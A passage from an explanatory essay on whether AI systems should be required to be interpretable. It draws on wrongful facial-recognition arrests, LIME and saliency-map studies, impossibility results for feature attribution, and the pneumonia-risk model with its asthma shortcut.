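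Richardson spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, which suggests that police arrested him in February or early March. His time cards showed that he had been at work while the suspect was selling the car. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor", but Reason found no investigative steps other than facial recognition and the line-up.

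In both cases the evidence that cleared the person was ordinary paperwork, which already existed when the police asked for a warrant.

The ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by July 2026, up from 14 in April. The true number is higher, because the ACLU's list leaves out at least two people discussed below, Alain Vizcay Osorio and Jason Killinger, and some cases take years to surface. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, for example, but her case became public only in April 2026. The count also can't be converted into an error rate without knowing the number of searches. British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on their national database, so even a small error rate could produce many false leads.

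### What an explanation would have shown

A faithful explanation of the software's match with Lipps might have listed the distance between the eyes, the line of the jaw and the shape of the nose. These similarities would have been real, because the software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's. The investigator had already made a similar list by eye and been convinced by it that Lipps was the right woman, so a more precise list would probably have made things worse.

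Matching features are not new evidence. In the invented example with 38 innocent lookalikes, suppose the picture is too blurred to tell them from the culprit. If the culprit is in the database, the top candidate has one chance in 39 of being guilty, or about 2.6%. If not, the chance is zero. Pointing out features they all share does not change these odds. A home address 400 miles from the crime would lower the one-in-39 chance, because most of the lookalikes will live far away and the culprit probably lives nearby.

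A photo line-up has the same fault. Police surround the suspect's photo with "fillers", photos of innocent people who look like the suspect. If the software matched the suspect wrongly, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, while the fillers were chosen only because they look like him. He is therefore likely to look most like the person the witness remembers. The ACLU argues in its complaint that a witness who picks him repeats the software's error, and that this happened in more than half of the 15 known cases.

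Dillon's arrest is one of them. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in November 2023. Two months later, the restaurant's manager looked at six photos and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon. She had also described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. He told the detective that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, but according to the complaint, nobody compared this with the footage. A list of differences between the two faces, unlike a list of similarities, might have helped him if the picture was sharp enough to show a scar.

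Face-recognition software can match a suspect to someone who looks little like him. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from an Argentine legal news site, describes Osorio's case. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer put a still from the bank's camera through face-recognition software, which linked it to a police photo of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. In the court file's images, Osorio and the suspect had little in common except that both were Black men with facial hair. Their head shapes, features, haircuts and complexions differed. Osorio spent 15 days in jail in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the case that May after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

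The case for the strict requirement is stronger here. If a faithful explanation had shown that the match depended mainly on a beard and skin colour, a careful detective would have discarded it. But Kilmer had both pictures, and looking at them should have been enough. The same applies to a casino in Reno, Nevada, where a former security guard swore that he received up to a dozen false matches a day with scores of 100%, some with no physical resemblance. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a casual look exposed one false match with a score of at least 99.7%. (The casino's security director said about 10% of alerts were false, and the guard said up to half were.) An explanation could help the developers learn why false matches score so highly, but the guards didn't need one to know that the match was wrong.

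### Warnings about image quality and uncertainty

Information about the search might have been more useful to the police than information about the face. The ACLU alleges that the picture used to find Dillon was a phone photo of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage, with the man's face in partial shadow and turned away from the camera. The sergeant who ran the search reported "a 93% match on facial features" to the detective. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not mention the picture's poor quality, the number of candidates or their scores, or the rule that a match is only a lead. The 93% figure then went into the arrest warrant application.

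Someone who read "blurred picture, one of many candidates, culprit may not be in the database" would have had less reason to be confident than someone who read "93% match". But several cases suggest that officers can ignore such a warning. In 2015, detectives in Jacksonville were searching for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine, and the software returned Willie Allen Lynch as a low-confidence match. An analyst still told officers that Lynch was the likely culprit. Police in Jacksonville Beach and in Florence had written policies that treated a match only as a lead. According to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief for the defence, an Ohio detective who had received that warning left the face search out of his search warrant application and wrote only that police had "received an identification".

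A quality warning would not have helped Osorio, because the bank's camera had recorded the suspect's face unobstructed. A confidence score can also mislead, as the 100% matches in Reno did. Converting a score into an accurate probability would require estimating the chance that the culprit is in the database, which cannot be done from the two photos.

A fixed minimum standard for image quality looks more promising than a warning. If the software blocked searches with pictures that were too dark or too small, officers would not get matches from those pictures that they could misread. This might well have prevented Dillon's arrest, though not Osorio's.

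Warnings can also reach people other than the investigating officer. A judge who knows that an "identification" came from software can refuse the warrant, and a defendant who knows it can challenge the match. In *State v. Miles*, a murder case, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that defendants are entitled to information about the face-recognition tools used in an investigation. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation that submitted a brief in the case, the court called such basic information, in most cases, "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial". Disclosure to a defendant helps only after an arrest, but it still matters. Lynch maintained that the match was false and was denied the material he needed to contest it.

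### Evidence from outside the search

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face match and a line-up, and held him for about 30 hours. The city later paid him $300,000, and the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit changed the rules on how police may use face matches. As Eurasia Review describes the new rules, detectives may not base a line-up on a face match alone, and a match followed by a line-up is not enough to justify an arrest warrant. They must also document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it. Eurasia Review suggests testing a case by asking what would still connect the person with the crime if the name suggested by the software were removed from the file.

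The police appear to have had no independent evidence against Lipps or Richardson. Besides the face recognition match, they had an officer's comparison of photos for Lipps and a line-up for Richardson. The Detroit rule would have blocked both warrants, and a detective looking for independent evidence would probably have found the bank records or time cards.

When Osorio sued Kilmer, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, reached a narrower conclusion. He ruled on 6 November 2026 that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). To get the warrant, Kilmer had told the court only that he had found Osorio's photo with "investigative tools" and that the men matched. Meredith compared this to a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball,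 a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and then swears that he used investigative tools. He wrote that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting it without question is much the same in principle.

The judge had to accept Osorio's allegations at this stage, so the ruling does not decide who is right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still gain immunity once the evidence is in. But the reasoning matters for the strict requirement. Meredith objected that the detective had not corroborated the match and had concealed where it came from. He did not raise the lack of an explanation for how the software had produced the match, and having one would not have met his objections.

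The Kentucky ruling might not have protected Richardson, because the police in his case could point to a line-up. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, after a face search and a line-up in which the victim picked her photo. A different federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police who used* that the judge found her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. The ban on arrests that depend on a match and a line-up, which Indiana also has, therefore rules out arrests that the courts may allow.

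The ACLU lists three wrongful arrests in Detroit, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because some cases take a long time to become public. Others consider any such rule inadequate. At least twenty American jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, and Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls it "simply too dangerous" for police to use at all.

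The Australian trial suggests that rules can contain the harm when officers follow them. Its officers may not arrest someone on an alert alone, and they can check the identity of the person they stop. In Reno, Killinger was leaving the casino in September 2023 when its system matched him with a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. He carried several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photo. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected him of conspiring with somebody at the licensing office and arrested him. The officer later testified, it reports, that the match had required corroboration and that there was none. The two systems may differ in quality, but both produced false live alerts, which led to questions in Perth and several hours in handcuffs for Killinger.

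The result of a human review also has to reach whoever acts on the alert. In October 2025, software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's crisp packet as a gun, and police surrounded him. The school district said that its security staff had already checked and cancelled the alert, but that the principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the matter to the school's police officer.

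## The wolf and husky classifier, and whether explanations find hidden faults

In the two cases so far, a list of features would have alarmed hardly anyone, because gorillas do have dark faces and the investigator in Fargo saw a real likeness. The favourite example of those who think explanations do reveal faults is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Most people who learn this stop trusting it. The example comes from an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a method for producing post hoc explanations of any classifier.

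### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output at a time and does not need access to the classifier's internal numbers. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photo. It then makes many variants of the input by removing random parts, which in a photo means turning patches grey, and records the classifier's score for each variant. Finally, it fits a small linear model to these scores, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. This model gives each part a number and predicts the classifier's score for a variant by adding up the numbers of the parts that remain. LIME shows the user the parts with the largest numbers.

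Formally, the explanation of an input $x$ is the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \text{where}\quad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is a variant of the input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the variant keeps. The sum adds up the squared differences between the two models' scores, each multiplied by the variant's weight, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model that uses more than $K$ parts and zero otherwise, which limits the length of the explanation.

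Suppose a photo has only two patches, the animal and the snow, and the weight halves with each patch that turns grey. The scores below are invented.

| Variant | Weight | Classifier's "wolf" score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Animal greyed out | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Snow greyed out | 1/2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both greyed out | 1/4 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

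The linear model with the smallest weighted error starts at 0.07 and adds 0.75 if the snow is visible and 0.07 if the animal is visible. It fits the last row worst because that row has the lowest weight. If $K$ were one, LIME would report only the snow.

Real explanations use thousands of variants. With 5,000 of them, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain an output from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

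To check whether LIME's explanations are faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues needed classifiers whose features they already knew. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words to classify any one book or DVD review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. That is a good result, but nobody can repeat the check on a large network, because its true features are unknown.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two kinds of classifier that LIME cannot explain well. If a classifier labels sepia photos "retro", no single patch is responsible, so an explanation made of patches will miss the reason. If a classifier behaves erratically even for close variants of the input, no linear model will fit, although a large error reveals the poor fit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that methods that alter the input may produce inputs unlike anything in the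 training data. Part of the change in score may then come from the unfamiliar grey holes in the photo rather than from the missing snow.

### A fault in a real collection of texts

The wolf and husky experiment made LIME famous, but the same paper contains a more persuasive one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard collection of online discussion group messages. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

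They compared this classifier with a second version, trained after many of the useless features had been removed by hand. To test both versions on outside data, they collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects.

| | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on outside web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by the held-out posts would have chosen the original, which was barely better than a coin toss on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people from an online job marketplace which classifier would do better in the real world. They knew a little about religion and were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and were good at picking the cleaned classifier. LIME's explanations helped them more than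 those of a simpler method that deletes influential words one at a time. They also did better when the six posts were chosen to cover many of the important words than when the posts were random.

In a follow-up, other people saw only the original classifier's explanations and marked words that it should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to new people, repeating the process for three rounds. Each chain of three people took just under 11 minutes, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

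Nobody planted this fault. Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had published classifiers trained on this collection without realising that the classifiers would fail elsewhere. They also cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data and still didn't notice the problem. This is good evidence for the strict requirement, since the explanations revealed a fault that the usual test didn't show and people missed when they looked at errors.

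Testing the classifier on the web pages also revealed the fault, and would have done so without LIME. The test did not show which words to remove, so the explanations were more useful for repairing the classifier than for deciding not to deploy it. The fault was also easy to recognise in the explanations because "Host" obviously has nothing to do with atheism, whereas few people could say whether a faint texture in a scan has anything to do with a disease.

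### What the wolf experiment tested

Ribeiro and colleagues made the wolf and husky classifier bad on purpose. They chose 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from Google's Inception network. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again.

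| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These changes are large for such a small group, but the experiment had no control group. Every student answered the same questions twice about the same ten photos, and some might have thought of the snow on a second look anyway. No one saw explanations of a sound classifier either, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations make people distrust bad classifiers in particular or all classifiers. The photos were also a strong hint, since the only two errors were the two animals with the wrong background. Nearly half of the students had already identified the snow before they saw an explanation.

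Later works often retell the experiment as an accident. The instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for instance, describe a model that "mistakenly" learned to associate snow with wolves. A better example is a real accident cited in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), from 2019 work on a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. Like the discussion-group headers, the tag shows that explanations can find faults that nobody planted. It does not show how often they do, because the faults that researchers miss go unpublished.

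### Saliency maps that ignore the classifier

LIME is one of many feature attribution methods, which give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Most methods for making these maps use the network's internal workings. The simplest computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network, dropping negative values.

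In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the classifier at all. First, they scrambled a trained network's learned weights layer by layer, starting from the output. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised the images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a map reflects what a classifier has learned, it should change in both tests.

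The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last layer of image filters. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every number in the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its numbers changed almost at once, so a computer could tell the maps apart, but its map of a bird still looked like a bird to the eye after several blocks of the network were random.

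Adebayo and colleagues attribute this partly to how the maps are calculated. Methods like Integrated Gradients multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. For a white digit on a black background, the product is zero wherever the pixel is black, so the digit's shape shows up whatever the network has learned. They also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier. A developer who sees a bird's outline may well conclude that the classifier looked at the bird, although the outline would appear even if it hadn't.

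Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image classifier in the same way and found that its saliency maps changed a good deal. The tests can rule out a method but cannot show that one is accurate, because a map that changes with the network may still mark the wrong pixels. Earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues shows that people can also manipulate explanations to mislead.

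### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the wolf experiment, the researchers knew about the snow and chose photos that contained it. A developer about to release a classifier does not know in advance which spurious cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce the developer's position in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

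They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. In each collection they added an artefact to the training images of one category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the artefact to clean images from other categories and counted how often the model switched to the category that went with it. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact. (This check needs no explanation of the model, only a suspicion about the artefact.)

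They then applied six explanation methods, not including LIME, to both kinds of model. Four produced saliency maps: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The fifth, TCAV, measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. The sixth ranks training images by their influence on the output.

When the tester knew about the tag or the stripes and chose images that contained them, the saliency maps and TCAV could reveal the fault. They were less reliable for the blur, even when the tester knew about it. When the tester didn't know about the artefacts and looked at ordinary images, none of the methods reliably revealed any of them. This is unsurprising for saliency maps, because a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

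The saliency maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the artefact, on a scale where identical images score 1. For tagged dog photos, the maps scored 0.71–0.88 for faulty models and 0.73–0.81 for normal models, which ignored the tag. A highlighted tag on a dog photo is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses it. The gap was clearer for hand X-rays, where the maps scored 0.65–0.81 for faulty models and 0.46–0.61 for normal ones.

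In a further test, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
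|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning no method worked, because a rating of 3 does not reject the model. That is a fair verdict on the explanations as a safeguard, though it undersells them slightly. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, people who had received no warning rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, whereas people without explanations rated both the same. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which is the general suspicion that the wolf experiment could not rule out. (Among people who had received a warning but no explanation, the faulty model got the higher rating, so nobody should read too much into a single point.)

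These results weaken the case for strictly requiring interpretability as a way to find hidden faults, which is where the requirement seems most useful. If a regulator had made developers inspect saliency maps before release, the model that relied on a blurred background would probably have passed, and some normal models would have looked suspicious. However, the study tested only some of the available methods, and only on image classifiers.

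Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They argued that the earlier study's similarity scores are hard to interpret and not comparable across types of explanation. Instead, they trained a second classifier, the detector, to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models, trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the detector's accuracy, and random guessing would give 0.5.

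On two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, the detector did better than guessing with every type of explanation. With saliency maps from Integrated Gradients, it scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second collection, it was almost perfect even for images that did not contain the artefact and belonged to an unrelated category. People could see nothing unusual in those maps.

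So explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that human readers miss. But the shortcut was not wholly unknown, because the detector had learned from 70 models with the same fault. A developer who can train 70 models with a suspected artefact already knows what to look for. It would be easier to add the artefact to some images and see whether the output changes. The method would be much more useful if a detector trained on tags and stripes could recognise a model that relies on blur, but Cardozo and colleagues do not report such a test.

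### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

Some of these failures may have a mathematical cause. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that their designers regard as virtues. The first is completeness, which means that the numbers for all the features add up to the difference between the score for this input and the average score over a baseline:

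$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The baseline may be a single blank input or the whole training set. The second property, linearity, means that when the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

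Suppose a "wolf" score depends only on how bright the background is, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The photo has a brightness of 60 and the baseline is black. Three invented models all give 0.2 at a brightness of 0 and 0.8 at 60. The first model's score rises steadily and keeps rising after 60. The second's rises to 0.9 at 40 and then falls, and is still falling at 60. The third's reaches 0.8 at 40 and stays there until 80. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the photo's score minus the baseline's, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for all three. A slightly brighter background would raise the first model's score, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged, but a user can't tell which would happen from the attribution.

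Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Imagine a user who must decide between two accounts of how the classifier behaves near an input and who sees only the attribution. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising the second account when it is true, and specificity the chance of recognising the first, both in the worst case. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

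Tossing a coin achieves one half for each, so the attribution gives no guarantee of doing better than a coin.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about. A black baseline image meets the second condition for most photos. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

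The worst case may be rare, because training could produce networks for which attributions work. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tables of data and three image collections, training ten networks on each. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

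The image experiments treated single pixels as features and changed them by up to 10% of their range. In the wolf experiment, LIME removed a whole region of snow to determine whether that region mattered. The image results therefore do not refute the wolf experiment, though they are a good reason not to use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the classifier directly, for instance by varying a watermark many times and recording the outputs to see whether it matters. In their example, the watermark has ten pixels and the classifier's score cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For one feature instead of ten, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five runs, because $1 - 0.6^5 \approx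 0.92$. AlgorithmWatch did much the same when it darkened the skin of cartoon characters and saw the labels change. But direct testing works only for features that somebody has thought of, so it does not solve the problem of unknown shortcuts either.

### Newer methods and stricter standards

Work from 2026 mostly confirms these doubts about attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. SHAP's scores predicted the size of the effects modestly, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups. The lower correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation. The scores did not predict the direction, which fits the example of the three wolf models. The plain weights of a linear model predicted the direction better, with a correlation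 of 0.41.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the usual tests of faithfulness are not equivalent. Besides deleting the top-ranked features, testers can keep only those features and measure how far the score drops. They can also check whether the numbers assigned to the features add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. Complete methods pass this last test automatically, including the two that did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. A vendor's claim that an explanation method is "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test.

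Other researchers have tried to find shortcuts without specifying them in advance. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) collect explanations for many recordings, group the sounds that recur and give the groups to a person to check. This showed that one classifier recognised applause by the laughter that came with it. Looking for patterns across many explanations seems more promising than studying them one by one, because a single recording containing laughter proves little. But the researchers had selected the recordings to control which sounds occurred together, so they knew where the fault was.

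*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that change the classifier's output. A teacher judges whether each alteration should have changed the output. If adding snow to a picture of a husky changed the label to "wolf", the teacher would object, and further training would correct the classifier. The method needed no prior knowledge of the shortcut and did better than competing methods on five datasets. The teacher still has to recognise a bad reason, which is easy for snow and harder for subtle differences between tissue samples.

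Interpretable models also learn shortcuts, although they make them easier to see. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* studies image classifiers that base their outputs on concepts people can recognise, and its instructions warn participants that these classifiers learn shortcuts too. Participants see the concepts a classifier relies on and mark the irrelevant ones for removal. Here too the researchers planted some of the suspicious concepts, for at least one of the two classifiers.

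Sanchez and Yu propose a stricter, five-tier standard for all such methods in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. The first tier requires an explanation to suit the task and reflect the model. The second requires that independent experts can check it, preferably without knowing which explanations are real and which are meaningless controls. The third requires stable explanations that mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. The fourth requires tests on dozens of tasks, including some where researchers know the right answer, and the fifth requires new predictions that later experiments confirm. The wolf experiment would rank low on this scale because it had one task, one planted fault and no meaningless explanations for comparison.

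Sanchez and Yu grade four methods, and none gets the top grade in the second or fourth tier. The best performer is iterative random forests, which finds combinations of features in a large set of decision trees. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations that the method had picked out. Yu helped develop all four methods, so independent grades would be useful. LIME and SHAP have not been graded.

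The heart study tested whether explanations can lead to discoveries in biology, which is different from catching a classifier that uses the wrong features. CD-T, another of the four methods, comes closer to catching such a classifier. It highlighted influential words for a model that graded prostate cancer from pathology reports, and it helped urologists tell better models from worse ones. Sanchez and Yu still gave it only partial marks because it was unclear whether doctors could translate what it found inside the model into medical reasons.

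## The pneumonia model and the chest X-ray shortcuts

Almost anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but spotting a bad reason in a medical model takes a specialist. One famous example is a rule about asthma that researchers found in their own pneumonia models in the mid-1990s.

### The asthma rule

The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, who had worked on the project, describes it with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They note that keeping low-risk patients out of hospital saves money and is also safer for the patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

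The most accurate models were neural networks. The usual measure for such models is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's datasets, the network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a single weight and adds up the results, had 0.77.

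Another method produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. This pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital.

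The following invented figures show how such a rule can be accurate and dangerous at once.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Care they received | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Deaths with that care | 50 (5%) | 990 (11%) |
| Deaths if all had gone home | 200 (20%) | 1,080 (12%) |

A model trained on these records learns that the risk is 5% with asthma and 11% without. Its predictions are also right for held-out patients, who received the same care. But if the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all 1,000 asthmatics go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50. The records contain

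$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.05,$$

while the decision to send a patient home depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 0.20.$$

More records of the same kind would make the estimate of 5% more precise and would not bring it any closer to 20%.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma feature or without the asthmatic patients, but they still did not use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, Caruana and colleagues write that if pregnant women also receive intensive treatment for pneumonia, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers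 could correct it by changing one weight.

The team applied the strict requirement in practice and accepted a loss of accuracy to meet it. Caruana still defended the principle two decades later. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model trained on a million patients that reaches an AUC of 0.95 in tests, and says it is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

Since nobody used the networks on patients, nobody knows how much harm they would have done. Doctors who already sent asthmatics to intensive care would probably have ignored a low risk score for an asthmatic patient, but they might not have noticed a mistake about a less familiar group.

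### One curve per feature

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets to find out whether a model could be both readable and as accurate as a black box. They used a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads off the curves. They also allowed a few terms that depend on two features at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

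Here $p$ is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a term for a pair of features, which people can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

For example, a score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, close to the average in these data. The curve for age adds 0.35 at 86, and the curve for temperature adds about 1 for a fever above 41.5°C. An 86-year-old with such a fever who is otherwise average has a score of −0.85 and a risk of about 30%. A doctor can check each step of this calculation.

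The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and recorded 46 features for each, including age, blood tests and X-ray findings. The training procedure first fitted the 46 curves, using many small decision trees, and then looked for pairs of features that explained some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The test set of 4,352 patients gave these results:

| Model | AUC |
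|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as the two black boxes. The comparison does not include neural networks, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put it at about 0.86, level with the additive model.

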